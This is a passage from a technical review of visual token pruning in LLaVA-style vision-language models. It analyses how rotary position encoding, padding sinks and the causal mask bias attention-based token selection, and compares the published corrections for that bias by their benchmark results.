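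Wu and colleagues' results for the early layers seem to conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, who found that random selection outperformed FastV there. The measure may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues score each token alone and add up the scores, so ten nearly identical patches of a useful object count ten times. Accuracy depends on what the tokens show together, which favors a scattered selection. In Wu and colleagues' tests, too, methods that select for diversity did better than those that select by attention.

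They also used the measure to choose tokens, which gives an idea of how much accuracy an ideal selection could preserve. When they removed the 75 per cent of tokens with the least information, LLaVA-1.5-7B did better than with the full image on both MME and TextVQA. Ranking the tokens this way requires the correct answer, which gives the method an unfair advantage and makes it unusable in practice. Still, the result suggests that a budget of 144 tokens does not in itself lower FastV's scores on these benchmarks.

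### Attributing the loss to position

The best-supported conclusion from these experiments is that FastV's early selection is poor. At the same budget and with the original position numbers, other selections keep far more localization accuracy in LLaVA-type models. Position bias is a likely reason, because it concentrates the selected tokens in one part of the image, which the bands test shows is not the most useful part.

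The size of the bias's contribution to the accuracy loss is harder to determine. Random choice, a regular grid and CDPruner replace FastV's score entirely, which removes more than its preference for late tokens, and they also reduce duplication among the retained tokens. A ranking with no position bias could still select a tight cluster of similar patches, for example around one striking object, and do worse than random choice for that reason. The window version is closer to a controlled test because it keeps the score, but it spreads the retained tokens evenly across every image, even when the relevant patches are close together.

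SparseVLM's results show that the strength of the bias doesn't predict the loss in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that SparseVLM had a weaker bias toward late tokens than FastV on all four benchmarks, and it also did better than FastV in Wen and colleagues' general tests. On localization, however, it averaged only 4.8 against FastV's 18.8. That failure may come from SparseVLM's merging or staged pruning rather than its position bias.

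Task accuracy is also not enough to identify the cause of the bias, because a model that receives the same patches gives the same answers regardless of how they were selected. To separate the possible causes, an experiment must change the position information in the score while keeping the model, the token budget and the numbering of the retained tokens fixed.

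## Experiments that remove position from the score

Endo et al. and Zhang et al. each ran an experiment close to this. They recomputed last-token attention so that distance no longer affected the ranking of the visual tokens, pruned by the new ranking, and changed nothing else in the model. Zhao et al. repeated one of the two experiments and got a different result. Removing position could eliminate the preference for the bottom of the image without improving the choice of tokens, so the outcome depends on which of these effects is being tested.

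### RoPE-free and equal-position scores

Endo and colleagues compute a RoPE-free score, which is the attention from the last prompt token without rotating the queries and keys. They use this score only to rank the visual tokens, and the model's own attention keeps the rotation in every layer. Zhang and colleagues use an equal-position score, which keeps the rotation but gives every visual token the same position number.

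The equal-position score replaces the distance Δ in the 1D RoPE logit formula with one constant *c* for all visual tokens. Leaving out the rotation gives the same logits as setting *c* = 0. With either score, two patches with identical keys rank equally wherever they are in the image.

The RoPE-free score also removes the offset between text and image. The heads learned to work with an image some distance before the end of the question, and none learned to handle an image patch at distance zero, which occurs in training only when a token attends to itself. Over 50 tokens, 28 of the 64 planes turn by more than a radian when the RoPE base is 10,000. A plane that turns by 0.06 radians per token makes nearly half a turn over that distance. If a query and key point the same way in this plane before rotation, the plane lowers the logit at distance 50 but raises the RoPE-free score.

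The equal-position score also changes distances, because it moves most patches from their true positions. But if the shared position is within the image, the distance stays in the range the heads were trained on.

Removing RoPE from the score can also change how much each head affects the ranking of patches. A head that gives nearly all its attention to nearby text, as some early heads in Gemma 7B do, has little influence on which patches remain after pruning. If that focus depends entirely on RoPE, the RoPE-free score spreads the head's attention over the whole input, and the head starts to affect the ranking. Endo and colleagues caution that removing RoPE may have unintended effects on the attention weights.

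### Whether the preference for the bottom disappears

Both scores remove the direct effect of rotary distance by design. In the example images that Endo and colleagues show, the tokens kept by the RoPE-free score no longer cluster at the bottom, and Zhang and colleagues say that their change eliminates the bias. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the bias itself. The earlier measurement gave an average position 80.7 per cent of the way down the image. Repeating it with the RoPE-free score would show how much of the shift remains.

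Removing RoPE from the score may well leave some position bias. *ShaRP* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on pruning video tokens, argues that bias remains from earlier layers and from the vision encoder. By layer 3, the tokens have already passed through layers with rotary attention and a causal mask, so their content can depend on their position. One could check this by computing the RoPE-free score in the first layer, where only the vision encoder could have added information about position.

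If the clustering disappears, the content at the bottom of photographs can't be its main cause, because the patches and their unrotated keys are the same as before. However, the result would not show whether the cause is RoPE or training, because both scores would remove any decay that comes from the formula and any learned preference for recent tokens stored in the angles $\varphi_j$.

### Accuracy with the RoPE-free score

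Endo and colleagues compared five ways of choosing tokens in their Llama 2 model. Two do not use the question. One is the regular grid of every second token, and the other is a density method, which picks tokens that represent groups of similar tokens. The combined method adds a coarser grid of every third token in each direction to the tokens with the highest RoPE-free scores. The first three columns give the average over the four localization benchmarks, and the unpruned model with the SigLIP encoder scores 53.2.

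| Selection | Localization, *K* = 3 | Localization, *K* = 8 | Localization, *K* = 3, DINOv2 + SigLIP | TextVQA, *K* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV's score | 5.9 | 23.3 | 27.2 | 31.8 |
| RoPE-free score | 16.7 | 27.3 | 37.2 | 41.6 |
| Density | 23.9 | 23.6 | 20.5 | 39.9 |
| Grid | 28.0 | 30.3 | 38.3 | 41.4 |
| RoPE-free score and coarse grid | 27.2 | 35.6 | 46.3 | 46.6 |

Removing the rotation nearly triples localization accuracy at *K* = 3. The gain is smaller at *K* = 8, where the bias is weaker, as expected if the gain comes from removing the bias. With the other encoder, the gain is again about 10 points, although FastV starts from a much higher score.

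Even so, at *K* = 3 the RoPE-free score closes only about half of the average gap between FastV and the grid, and the result varies by task. On RefCOCO, the grid does much better, at 33.3 against 15.3. On OCID-Ref, which has cluttered scenes, the RoPE-free score is slightly ahead, at 22.9 against 20.6. It also matches the grid on TextVQA, and beats it there by 45.4 to 37.6 with the DINOv2 and SigLIP encoder. Endo and colleagues suggest that some tasks need detail from one region while others need coverage of the whole image.

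The combined method does better than either of its parts at *K* = 8, but it also keeps more tokens, which may account for part of its lead. The reported saving in computation suggests that it keeps about 240 of the 729 tokens, compared with 182 for the RoPE-free score alone and 196 for the grid.

Even without rotary distance in the score, attention identifies the relevant patches less well at layer 3 than at layer 8. Endo and colleagues recorded which tokens the RoPE-free score selected at these two layers, then gave the language model only those tokens from the start. On RefCOCO, the model scored 16.3 with the layer-3 selection and 29.8 with the layer-8 selection. Both selections were applied before the first layer, so the difference comes from which tokens were selected.

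### FEATHER

Endo and colleagues used these results to build a pruning method called FEATHER. It prunes with the combined method after layer 8, then prunes much more heavily after layer 16 using the RoPE-free score alone, because attention scores indicate relevance better by then. In the main configuration, 3.3 per cent of the visual tokens, or about 24 of 729, remain for the second half of the model.

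This configuration of FEATHER saves 64 per cent of the computation on visual tokens and scores 39.3 on localization. FastV scores 5.9 with a saving of 68 per cent, and PyramidDrop scores about 29 with 65 per cent. The comparison with FastV greatly overstates the effect of removing the rotation, because FEATHER also uses the grid and a second stage, and makes its first cut at layer 8, where FastV's own score already reaches 23.3.

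Endo and colleagues remove RoPE only from the ranking of tokens, so FEATHER still depends on position when it answers. Its localization score falls from 39.3 to 5.3 if the position numbers of the visual tokens are shuffled. Pathak and Han object that removing RoPE deprives the model of positional information it needs and so harms spatial reasoning, but this objection applies more strongly to removing RoPE from the whole model than to removing it from the ranking alone.

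The results give weak support to a milder version of the objection, that the ranking itself may need some spatial information. At *K* = 3, the only one of the twelve benchmarks that gets worse without rotation is VSR, which tests spatial relations. Its score falls by 1.1 points with one encoder and 2.0 with the other, but at *K* = 8 it rises by 0.4 points.

### The equal-position test and attention dispersion

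Zhang and colleagues tested the equal-position score on LLaVA-1.5-7B. It outperformed ordinary last-token attention on every benchmark they tried, which is good evidence that the positional part of the attention score was hurting performance. It still did worse than choosing tokens at random on some benchmarks, most notably POPE.

They attribute part of the remaining gap to what they call attention dispersion, meaning that the text's attention is spread too evenly over the image to single out the important patches. They compare it with the attention of CLIP's [CLS] token, a special token in the vision encoder that summarizes the image. The 20 per cent of patches that receive the most [CLS] attention get about 80 per cent of it. Zou and colleagues put the corresponding share for last-token attention at only about 40 per cent. Giving all visual tokens the same position doesn't make this attention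 noticeably more concentrated. Pruning by [CLS] attention did best on all the benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

Dispersion alone can't explain a bad ranking, though. Halving all the logits in a head would flatten its attention weights but leave their order unchanged, and pruning uses only the order. Averaging over heads also flattens the scores, even if each head concentrates on a few patches. The ranking is good only if the small differences between patches reflect relevance to the question. If they mostly reflect something else, such as texture, the ranking will depend mostly on that once position is removed.

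The low POPE score may also be due to redundancy among the selected patches, which random selection largely avoids. The success of Endo and colleagues' combined method fits this explanation, since its grid adds coverage that selection by attention score lacks.

### Different rankings from the same unrotated products

Athi, Ankireddy and colleagues (2026) show in *Vision Token Pruning via Query-Vision Interaction Decomposition* that much depends on how a score uses the queries and keys. At layer 3 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they take the dot product of every question token's query with every visual token's key, without rotation or softmax. For each head, this gives a matrix with one row per question token and one column per visual token.

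They then rank the visual tokens in two ways. The simple score is the sum of the squared products in a token's column. The other uses singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into separate patterns of interaction and orders them by strength. If $\sigma_k$ is the strength of pattern *k* and $V_{jk}$ is the part that visual token *j* plays in it, the two scores are

$$s_j^{\text{simple}} = \sum_k \sigma_k^2 V_{jk}^2, \qquad s_j^{\text{SVD}} = \sum_{k=1}^{16} V_{jk}^2$$

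The strongest patterns dominate the first score, while the second gives the 16 strongest equal weight. With 128 tokens retained, the model keeps 73.2 per cent of its unpruned performance with the first score and 96.5 per cent with the second, averaged over five benchmarks, none of which tests localization. Both scores leave out rotary distance, so it can't account for the 23-point gap.

Athi and colleagues conclude that the dominant patterns capture what is relevant to the question, but their results support this less clearly for the strongest pattern. It retains only 67.8 per cent of the performance when used alone, whereas the first four together retain 94.2 per cent. The strongest pattern may reflect something that many visual keys share, whatever the question. Equal weighting also favors tokens with distinctive interactions, so the better score may succeed partly because it selects more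 varied tokens.

The simple score differs from Endo and colleagues' RoPE-free score in that it uses all the question's tokens and squares the products, so a strongly negative match counts as much as a strongly positive one. Its failure therefore doesn't show that their score is bad. Useful information seems to be available very early. With the better score, choosing the tokens at layer 1 instead of layer 3 lowers the average over six benchmarks only from 96.7 to 96.1 per cent.

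### The conflicting replication

Zhao and colleagues added the RoPE-free score to FastV on LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping 128 visual tokens. The average score over ten benchmarks fell from 59.6 to 58.4. Scores fell on six benchmarks and rose on four.

The largest gain was on MM-Vet, from 25.2 to 30.0, but that benchmark has only 218 questions. Without it, the average would fall by 1.9 points instead of 1.2. The drop on VQAv2, which has more than 100,000 questions, is too large to be due to chance. MMBench scores also fell, by 4.1 points in English and 5.7 in Chinese.

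The experiment differs from the original in several ways:

| | Endo and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
| Vision encoder | SigLIP, alone or with DINOv2 | CLIP |
| Pruning layer | 3 and 8 | 2 |
| Visual tokens kept | 182 of 729 (25%) | 128 of 576 (22%) |
| Benchmarks | 12, four of them for localization | 10, none for localization |

The replication missed the largest gains, which were on localization, because of its choice of benchmarks. But the two studies' results also differ on benchmarks they share, so that choice doesn't explain the whole conflict. Endo and colleagues' figures are for *K* = 3 with the SigLIP encoder.

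| Benchmark | Endo and colleagues, FastV | Endo and colleagues, RoPE-free | Zhao and colleagues, FastV | Zhao and colleagues, RoPE-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 72.7 | 76.0 | 73.2 | 69.7 |
| GQA | 58.4 | 61.2 | 55.8 | 54.2 |
| VizWiz | 56.3 | 57.3 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
| TextVQA | 31.8 | 41.6 | 56.9 | 57.9 |
| POPE | 83.2 | 85.2 | 72.0 | 73.9 |

POPE scores improve by about the same amount in both studies. TextVQA scores also improve in both, but by much less in the replication, probably because its prompt already includes text read from the image. VQAv2 scores rise in one study and fall in the other, although FastV starts from almost the same score in both. The token budgets are similar, so they are unlikely to explain this difference.

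The pruning layer could matter, since attention in LLaVA-1.5 changes markedly after the second layer. Endo and colleagues' RoPE-free selection also worked much better at layer 8 than at layer 3, so it may be even worse at layer 2. Athi and colleagues' results suggest that the unrotated queries and keys contain useful information at layer 2, but a plain average over heads may not extract it.

Padding is another possible explanation. The blank rows above and below a 4:3 photograph come to 144 tokens, more than the budget of 128, and Zhao and colleagues found that such tokens receive a lot of attention. Distance lowers the ordinary FastV scores of the blank rows at the top, so removing the rotation could cause FastV to keep them.

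The position numbers of the tokens left after pruning might also matter. Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 attends less to tokens that keep their original numbers, and this would hurt a selection spread over the image more than it would hurt FastV's selection.

A control in Zhao and colleagues' paper makes both padding and numbering less convincing as the main cause. Using the same model and budget, they kept the rotation and instead divided the average positional trend out of the scores. The ten-benchmark average rose to 61.7 and no benchmark got worse, whereas removing the rotation had hurt performance. This correction also favors a more even spread of tokens, and it doesn't specifically address padding.

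Leaving out the rotation probably damages the score in LLaVA-1.5 in some other way, plausibly by removing the offset between text and image. Zhang and colleagues' result also suggests this, since the equal-position score keeps an offset and improved results on every benchmark they tried with the same model. However, their FastV baseline may not be comparable. With 128 tokens, they list a VQAv2 score of 61.8 for FastV, more than 11 points below Zhao and colleagues' figure, and a weaker baseline is easier to improve.

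Computing both scores on LLaVA-1.5 with the same code would test this explanation. If the offset is the problem, the equal-position score should beat the RoPE-free score at layer 2 even when neither can select padding. Varying the shared position would show how sensitive the ranking is to the offset, and repeating the comparison at layer 3 would show whether the original result depends on the layer.

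## Other causes of the bias, and corrections that keep rotary encoding

Several groups keep rotary encoding in the attention score and correct the position bias in other ways. They disagree about its cause, even in the same model. For LLaVA-1.5, Zhao and colleagues attribute the bias to a preference for recent tokens learned in language training, together with blank padding around the image. Pathak and Han attribute it to the rotary formula but correct it by changing the causal mask. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *PosPrune*, attribute it to the model's architecture in general. All three corrections improve accuracy, so the improvement alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

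### Recency learned from text

Zhao and colleagues argue that recency bias comes from the sequential order of training text and from training the model to predict the next token. Nearby words are usually the most useful for that prediction, so a language model could learn to favor them and then do the same with image patches. On this view, changing the position encoding can't fully remove the bias.

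They base this on earlier research on language models and don't test it themselves. Their only related experiment used the RoPE-free score, which lowered FastV's average accuracy. Their slope measure would have been a more direct test than accuracy, because a clearly positive slope without the rotation would mean that something other than rotary distance favors late tokens. However, they report slopes only for the original scores and for their correction.

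In the first layer of the language model, a learned preference for recent tokens can act only through RoPE. The keys of the visual tokens are computed directly from the projector's output, and the query directly from the word vector of the last prompt token, so neither has been through any attention in the language model. At this stage, RoPE's rotation is the only thing in the language model that gives them a position.

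The VisPruner paper found that later tokens were already overrepresented in LLaVA-1.5's first layer. The vision encoder or the content of the photographs could have contributed to that, but a recency preference separate from RoPE could not.

The claim that the recency bias would survive a change of encoding is more plausible in deeper layers. By then, a late visual token has been able to draw on more earlier tokens than an early one has, and a model could learn to use this difference as a cue to position. However, FastV takes its scores around layer 2, where information has had little opportunity to pass between tokens.

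### Attention sinks on padding

The blank strips that LLaVA-1.5 adds to make rectangular images square can act as attention sinks. Zhao and colleagues found that tokens from these strips have abnormally large values in a few dimensions of their vectors and receive a lot of attention, although they contain no part of the picture. In one of their examples, a question about a ruler, SparseVLM kept padding near the bottom of the image and discarded the patches showing the digits 2, 3 and 4, and the model answered incorrectly.

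To correct this, they set the scores of padding tokens to zero before ranking. They tested this separately from their correction for position, which divides each score by a fitted positional trend. The figures are averages over VQAv2, GQA and TextVQA for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 128 visual tokens.

| Correction | FastV | PyramidDrop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Positional trend divided out | 64.0 | 63.6 |
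| Padding scores set to zero | 64.2 | 63.8 |
| Both | 64.6 | 64.0 |

The two corrections overlap a good deal, although Zhao and colleagues call them complementary. On FastV, they gain 2.0 and 2.2 points separately but only 2.6 together, and the combined gain would be 4.2 if their effects were independent. The bottom strip of a landscape image probably accounts for much of the overlap. It is both blank and late in the sequence, so either correction lowers its rank.

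Padding can't explain why the bias favors the bottom of the image. The padding strips above and below a landscape image are equally large, so attention sinks on padding should raise attention at both ends of the sequence. The bias in square images, which need no padding, also suggests another cause.

Padding could have affected Endo and colleagues' results only if their model pads rectangular images to fit the vision encoder's square input, rather than stretching them. If it does pad them, the strips could have changed the size of the bias, but equal strips at the top and bottom would not on their own put the retained tokens an average of 80.7 per cent of the way down the image.

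Zhao and colleagues also varied what filled the strips. FastV's three-benchmark average was 62.0 with the average color, 62.0 with a constant color and 62.2 with random values, and the sinks stayed in the strips each time. When the strips mirrored the adjoining part of the photograph, the sinks moved to structured background areas, but the average rose only to 62.3. Excluding the strips from the ranking gave an average of 64.2.

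They conclude that sinks caused by padding are the primary source of biased pruning. The mirror test fits poorly with that conclusion, because accuracy barely improved even though the sinks left the padding. Excluding the padding may help mostly by reserving the token budget for the scene. In a 4:3 photograph, FastV then chooses its 128 tokens from the 432 that show the scene instead of from all 576. This helps whether sinks or distance decay had led FastV to select padding tokens. Mirrored strips would still waste tokens because they repeat parts of the photograph.

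Sinks also occur in images without padding. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SinkPruner*, found that about 1 per cent of visual tokens have unusually long vectors when they leave the vision encoder. These tokens come mostly from uniform areas such as sky and walls, and they receive the most attention from the encoder's [CLS] token. Their method merges these tokens into one and filters the rest before the language model starts, which reduces the share of sink tokens inside the language model by about 73 per cent.

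Some of the sinks in the language model therefore seem to originate in the encoder. Their effect on the selection depends on the picture, since a sink in the sky shifts the selection upward, against the usual bias, while one on a plain floor shifts it downward. Sinks can waste tokens in either case, so correcting for them may improve accuracy without addressing the preference for the bottom of the image.

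### The causal mask

Because of the causal mask, the bottom-right token in LLaVA-1.5 can contain information from all the other patches after one layer, while the top-left token can contain information from none of them. If the extra information makes the keys of late tokens match the last prompt token's query better, late tokens will receive more attention even without distance decay.

That effect may not occur, because mixing in many patches could also make late tokens more alike and less relevant to any particular question. The mask also can't account for a bias in the first layer, because the keys there don't yet contain information from other patches.

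Pathak and Han object to the mask because an image has no natural reading order, and the meaning of an early patch often depends on what surrounds it. Their method, ASAP, lets visual tokens attend to later visual tokens, but with a penalty. It first measures how well each visual token *j* matches the queries of all the visual tokens:

$$s_j = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} W_{ij}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of visual tokens and $W_{ij}$ is the scaled dot product before the softmax. The sums are then rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and multiplied by a chosen maximum, which gives a factor $\lambda_j$ for each token. The new mask leaves the logit unchanged if token *j* is token *i* itself or comes before it. If token *j* comes later, the causal mask would have blocked it, and the logit is instead

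$$W_{ij} + \ln \lambda_j$$

with a small minimum for $\lambda_j$ so that the logarithm stays finite. Adding $\ln \lambda_j$ before the softmax multiplies token *j*'s weight by $\lambda_j$ before normalization. An early patch can therefore attend almost freely to a later patch with a high sum and hardly at all to one with a low sum.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B with about 128 tokens, replacing FastV's scores with those from the bidirectional method raised TextVQA accuracy from 53.1 to 56.3 and the MME score from 1,283 to 1,375. Merging similar tokens and refilling the freed places raised these results to 57.4 and 1,472. The size of the MME gain is uncertain, because Pathak and Han's efficiency comparison, with the same model and budget, lists 1,365 for FastV and 1,418 for the full method, ASAP, on what appears to be the same measure. By those figures, ASAP leads by about 50 points instead of 189.

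This ablation doesn't separate the effect of the mask from that of the encoding. None of its versions changes RoPE, and the new mask doesn't directly affect the last prompt token, which could already attend to the whole image. ASAP also appears to rank patches by $s_j$ instead of FastV's score. If so, the ranking no longer depends on the question, because the visual tokens come before the question in the sequence.

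The change of score could reduce the bias without any help from the mask. The sum $s_j$ compares a patch with queries on both sides of it, and under the mean-cosine curve the direction makes no difference. The top and bottom of the image are then equal, and the center has an advantage of about

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln b}$$

over either end. With a base of 10,000 this is 0.08, compared with the drop of 0.27 from bottom to top for a last prompt token 50 places after the image. A fairer test of the mask would let visual tokens attend in both directions in the early layers and still rank them by last-token attention.

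### Dividing by a fitted trend

Zhao and colleagues treat the attention that visual token *i* receives as the product of a positional part and a content part:

$$a_i = b_i\,\hat{a}_i$$

They estimate the positional part with the exponential curve they use to measure the bias, and rank the tokens by

$$\hat{a}_i = \frac{a_i}{\mu e^{\sigma i/L}}$$

The constant μ is the same for every token, so only the slope σ affects the ranking. With FastV's slope of 0.91 on VQAv2, the correction reduces the last token's score by a factor of about 2.5 relative to the first token's. The correction changes only which tokens pruning keeps, and the model's attention still uses the original weights.

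This correction raises FastV's average across ten benchmarks from 59.6 to 61.7. Excluding padding as well raises it to 62.5, close to the unpruned model's 63.1. About two thirds of this further gain comes from POPE, where the score rises from 77.6 to 83.1.

Dividing each score by the average attention at its position is simpler but hardly helped. The ten-benchmark average rose only to 59.8. POPE and MM-Vet each improved by nearly five points, but scores on the other eight fell. Zhao and colleagues think the smooth curve works better because the average attention is too noisy.

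The same correction doesn't suit every task equally well. After the full correction, FastV's selection slope is close to zero on VQAv2, POPE and MME, but −0.47 on ScienceQA, where the original bias was weaker. There, the fitted curve makes the last visual token about 0.6 times as likely to be kept as the first. The ScienceQA score is 69.1 both before and after the correction, so this benchmark is evidently not very sensitive to which part of the image is kept.

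The gains are generally larger for methods with a stronger bias. On VQAv2, HiMAP and FastV have the steepest selection slopes, and their ten-benchmark averages rise the most, by 2.4 and 2.9 points. PyramidDrop gains 1.1 points, and SparseVLM, with the shallowest slope, gains 0.4. This pattern is consistent with the bias causing part of the accuracy loss, but HiMAP and FastV also started with the lowest scores, so they had more room to improve.

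The results at different depths have the same limitation. On TextVQA, the full correction improves FastV by 1.3 points when pruning follows layer 1, 0.6 points when it follows layer 8 and 0.1 points when it follows layer 16. The selection bias also weakens with depth, but the gain may shrink partly because FastV at layer 16 is already within 0.2 points of the unpruned model, which leaves little room for improvement.

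### Estimating the bias from photographs

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *D²Pruner*, divide by a measured average instead of a fitted curve. They give the model 1,000 random photographs from COCO, a large image collection, each with the same general request for a description. Averaging the last-token attention at each position gives the prior $A^{\text{bias}}$, and the corrected score is

$$A_i^{\text{rel}} = \frac{A_i}{A_i^{\text{bias}} + \epsilon}$$

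For images with a different number of tokens, D²Pruner resizes the prior by interpolation. Its second part removes redundancy by skipping tokens that are too similar to a high-scoring token it has already kept. For localization tasks, it also considers whether two patches are neighbors.

With 128 tokens kept on LLaVA-1.5-7B, D²Pruner retains 99.2 per cent of the unpruned performance over nine general benchmarks, and FastV retains 86.4 per cent. On localization, with 40 per cent of the tokens kept, D²Pruner retains 85.9 per cent and FastV 70.8 per cent. The gap on the general benchmarks is partly due to a weak baseline, since FastV has the same low VQAv2 score in this comparison as in the VisPruner paper.

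Zhang and colleagues also tested the corrected score without the redundancy step on localization tasks with LLaVA-1.5-7B. It beat FastV, and adding that step improved the results further. They show these results only in a chart, so it is hard to say how much of the full method's gain comes from removing bias.

PosPrune subtracts the bias instead of dividing by it. Its estimate is the average difference between shallow and deep attention, which Wang and colleagues measured at layers 2 and 20 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They assume that deep attention reflects mainly content, so that subtracting it leaves the positional part of shallow attention. A cubic polynomial fitted to the difference then gives the correction:

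$$A_i^{\text{corrected}} = A_i^{\text{shallow}} - \sum_{k=0}^{3} c_k i^k$$

Two separate sets of 800 examples from MME gave very similar bias curves, and so did examples from POPE. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the architecture, not the task. The similarity makes the type of question an unlikely cause, but all the curves come from one set of trained weights, so they don't show whether the bias comes from the architecture or from what the model learned in training.

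The difference between layers may also miss part of the bias. The VisPruner paper found that attention rises somewhat toward later tokens at every depth, and any rise that layers 2 and 20 share cancels out in PosPrune's estimate and stays in the corrected score.

PosPrune retains 98.5 per cent of LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance on eight benchmarks while using 15 per cent of the computation for visual tokens. The correction is only part of the method, as with D²Pruner. PosPrune first discards half the tokens near the edges of the image and a quarter of those in the center, which already removes some padding. In the language model, it then balances the corrected score against similarity to the tokens already chosen.

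With 72 tokens left, adding the positional correction to these other steps raised MME from 1,746 to 1,792 and ScienceQA from 67.8 to 68.2, both slightly above the unpruned model's scores. The effect depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight-line correction gave an MME score of 1,765 and a cubic gave 1,792, but a fifth-degree polynomial gave 1,663, far worse than no correction. Wang and colleagues took the calibration examples from MME and compared the polynomial degrees on MME and ScienceQA, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new data.

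### Estimating the bias from a black video

Xia and colleagues measure the bias without photographs. Their video method, ShaRP, gives the model a video consisting entirely of black frames and records the attention score $b_i$ for each visual token. It then subtracts part of this from the score for a real video:

$$\hat{a}_i = \tilde{a}_i - \lambda b_i$$

They set λ to 0.6 by experiment. The formula uses scores before the softmax, where subtraction amounts to division afterwards:

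$$\exp(\tilde{a}_i - \lambda b_i) = \frac{\exp(\tilde{a}_i)}{\exp(b_i)^{\lambda}}$$

Within a single head, ShaRP is similar to Zhao and colleagues' method, but its estimate comes from an input with no visual content.

Xia and colleagues attribute any variation in $b_i$ to the position encodings. That variation could equally come from the causal mask, or from attention sinks, which tend to form in uniform areas. An all-black video may produce stronger or differently placed sinks than a normal one, and the correction would then remove a pattern that the normal video doesn't have.

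They prune at the first layer of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a later LLaVA model that also accepts video. With about 15 per cent of the original computation, the full method retains 97.2 per cent of the unpruned model's performance, averaged over four video benchmarks. FastV retains 90.9 per cent and FEATHER 92.1 per cent with the same amount of computation.

ShaRP's ablation keeps 23.5 per cent of the tokens. The black-video correction alone raises the average score from 55.8 to 57.2. The other two parts of ShaRP, which restrict attention to similar stretches of the video and remove duplicate tokens, together reach 57.5 without the correction and 58.1 with it. The correction therefore adds 0.6 points when the other parts are present, compared with 1.4 on its own, presumably because they already prevent some of the same poor selections.

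### Comparing values instead of queries and keys

RoPE rotates queries and keys but leaves values alone. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IVC-Prune*, use this to build a score without rotary distance. They compare the value vectors of the text tokens with those of the visual tokens, as if the values were queries and keys:

$$s = \operatorname{Mean}\left(\operatorname{Softmax}\left(\frac{V_{\text{text}}V_{\text{img}}^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}}\right)\right)$$

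The softmax runs over the visual tokens, and the mean over the text tokens. The top 1 per cent of visual tokens then join the text tokens for a second round of scoring, which helps to find the remaining parts of large objects. Training doesn't directly teach the model to match values with each other, so there is less reason to expect this similarity to indicate relevance than there is for attention, and the argument for using it is based on the results.

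IVC-Prune also keeps some visual tokens solely for their position. Sun and colleagues argue that certain positions act as reference points for locating objects, and they choose those where one of these sums is largest:

$$V(m) = \sum_j \cos(m\theta_j), \qquad U(m) = \sum_j \sin(m\theta_j)$$

The first is the mean-cosine curve, up to a constant factor, evaluated at the token's position *m* instead of its distance from the text. It tends to be largest for the earliest tokens, so this rule keeps patches from the top of the image that FastV would probably drop.

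On LLaVA-1.5-7B, IVC-Prune keeps 28 per cent of the tokens and reaches 101.3 per cent of the unpruned average over nine benchmarks, while FastV keeps 30 per cent and reaches 99.3 per cent. These ratios are hard to interpret because the unpruned scores are low. Sun and colleagues report unpruned scores of 20.7 on TextVQA and 74.5 on POPE, whereas Zhao and colleagues report 58.2 and 85.9 for the same model.

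No ablation on LLaVA isolates the effect of the value score. Sun and colleagues compared it with text-to-image attention only on InternVL-2.5. Their method also chooses tokens at an intermediate layer, where the selection bias is already weaker. It then applies that choice to the stored keys and values of the earlier layers.

### Real regularities in the average

Dividing by average attention assumes that, over many images, only position makes one place receive more attention than another, which isn't true of photographs. If the important objects are usually near the center, good attention scores will be higher there on average, and the division will remove this useful pattern along with the bias.

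Suppose a model has no position bias and gives a patch an attention of 4 if it is relevant and 1 if it isn't. Central patches are relevant in 40 per cent of images and corner patches in 10 per cent. The average attention is then 2.2 in the center and 1.3 in the corners, and dividing by it gives these scores:

| Patch | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, corner | 4 | 3.1 |
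| Relevant, center | 4 | 1.8 |
| Irrelevant, corner | 1 | 0.8 |
| Irrelevant, center | 1 | 0.5 |

The relevant patches still rank above the irrelevant ones, but corner patches now rank first within each group. If the budget exceeds the number of relevant patches, irrelevant corner patches fill the remaining places. With noisier scores, some corner patches would also displace relevant central patches.

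D²Pruner is the most exposed to this risk. Zhang and colleagues describe their prior as the model's attention when there is no meaningful visual information, but they measure it on real photographs, and in LLaVA-1.5 it also includes attention to padding. If most of the calibration photographs are landscape, sinks in the padding raise the average attention in the top and bottom rows, and the correction will lower the scores of real content in those rows of a square image.

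A smooth exponential curve removes less because it can only rise or fall along the sequence, so any difference between the center and the edges stays in the scores. It would still remove a real vertical trend, such as more objects in the lower half of outdoor photographs. PosPrune's subtraction of deep attention offers some protection against removing real patterns, if deep attention reflects where relevant content usually lies. ShaRP uses black frames, which have no layout to remove.

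This suggests another reason why the exponential beat the raw average in Zhao and colleagues' test. The average may have removed useful regularities as well as adding noise. Either explanation could also account for the failure of PosPrune's fifth-degree polynomial. Using more calibration images would help to decide between them, because noise should shrink as the sample grows, while a real pattern should remain.

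### Why a successful correction doesn't identify the cause

These corrections act on the overall positional trend, whatever its cause. Dividing by the measured trend gives the same ranking for any mixture of effects from RoPE, the causal mask and sinks. The success of the exponential correction is therefore no evidence for learned recency over distance decay, and the gains from ASAP and PosPrune don't support the explanations given in those papers either.

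Better accuracy could also come from spreading the kept tokens more evenly across the image. Wen and colleagues' window version of FastV improved average results by giving each part of the image a quota of tokens, without estimating any bias. A correction based on the wrong cause, and even with a somewhat wrong shape, could help in the same way.

Choosing the right image and layer can exclude some causes of the bias. A square image needs no padding, a uniform image has none of the layout of photographs, and first-layer attention scores are computed before tokens mix under the causal mask. If last-token attention in the first layer still rose toward the bottom of a square black image, the remaining candidates would be RoPE, acting through the learned query and key matrices, and position information from the vision encoder. Repeating the measurement without RoPE's rotation would separate these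 two, because only the encoder's contribution would remain.

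## Whether the bias appears in other model families

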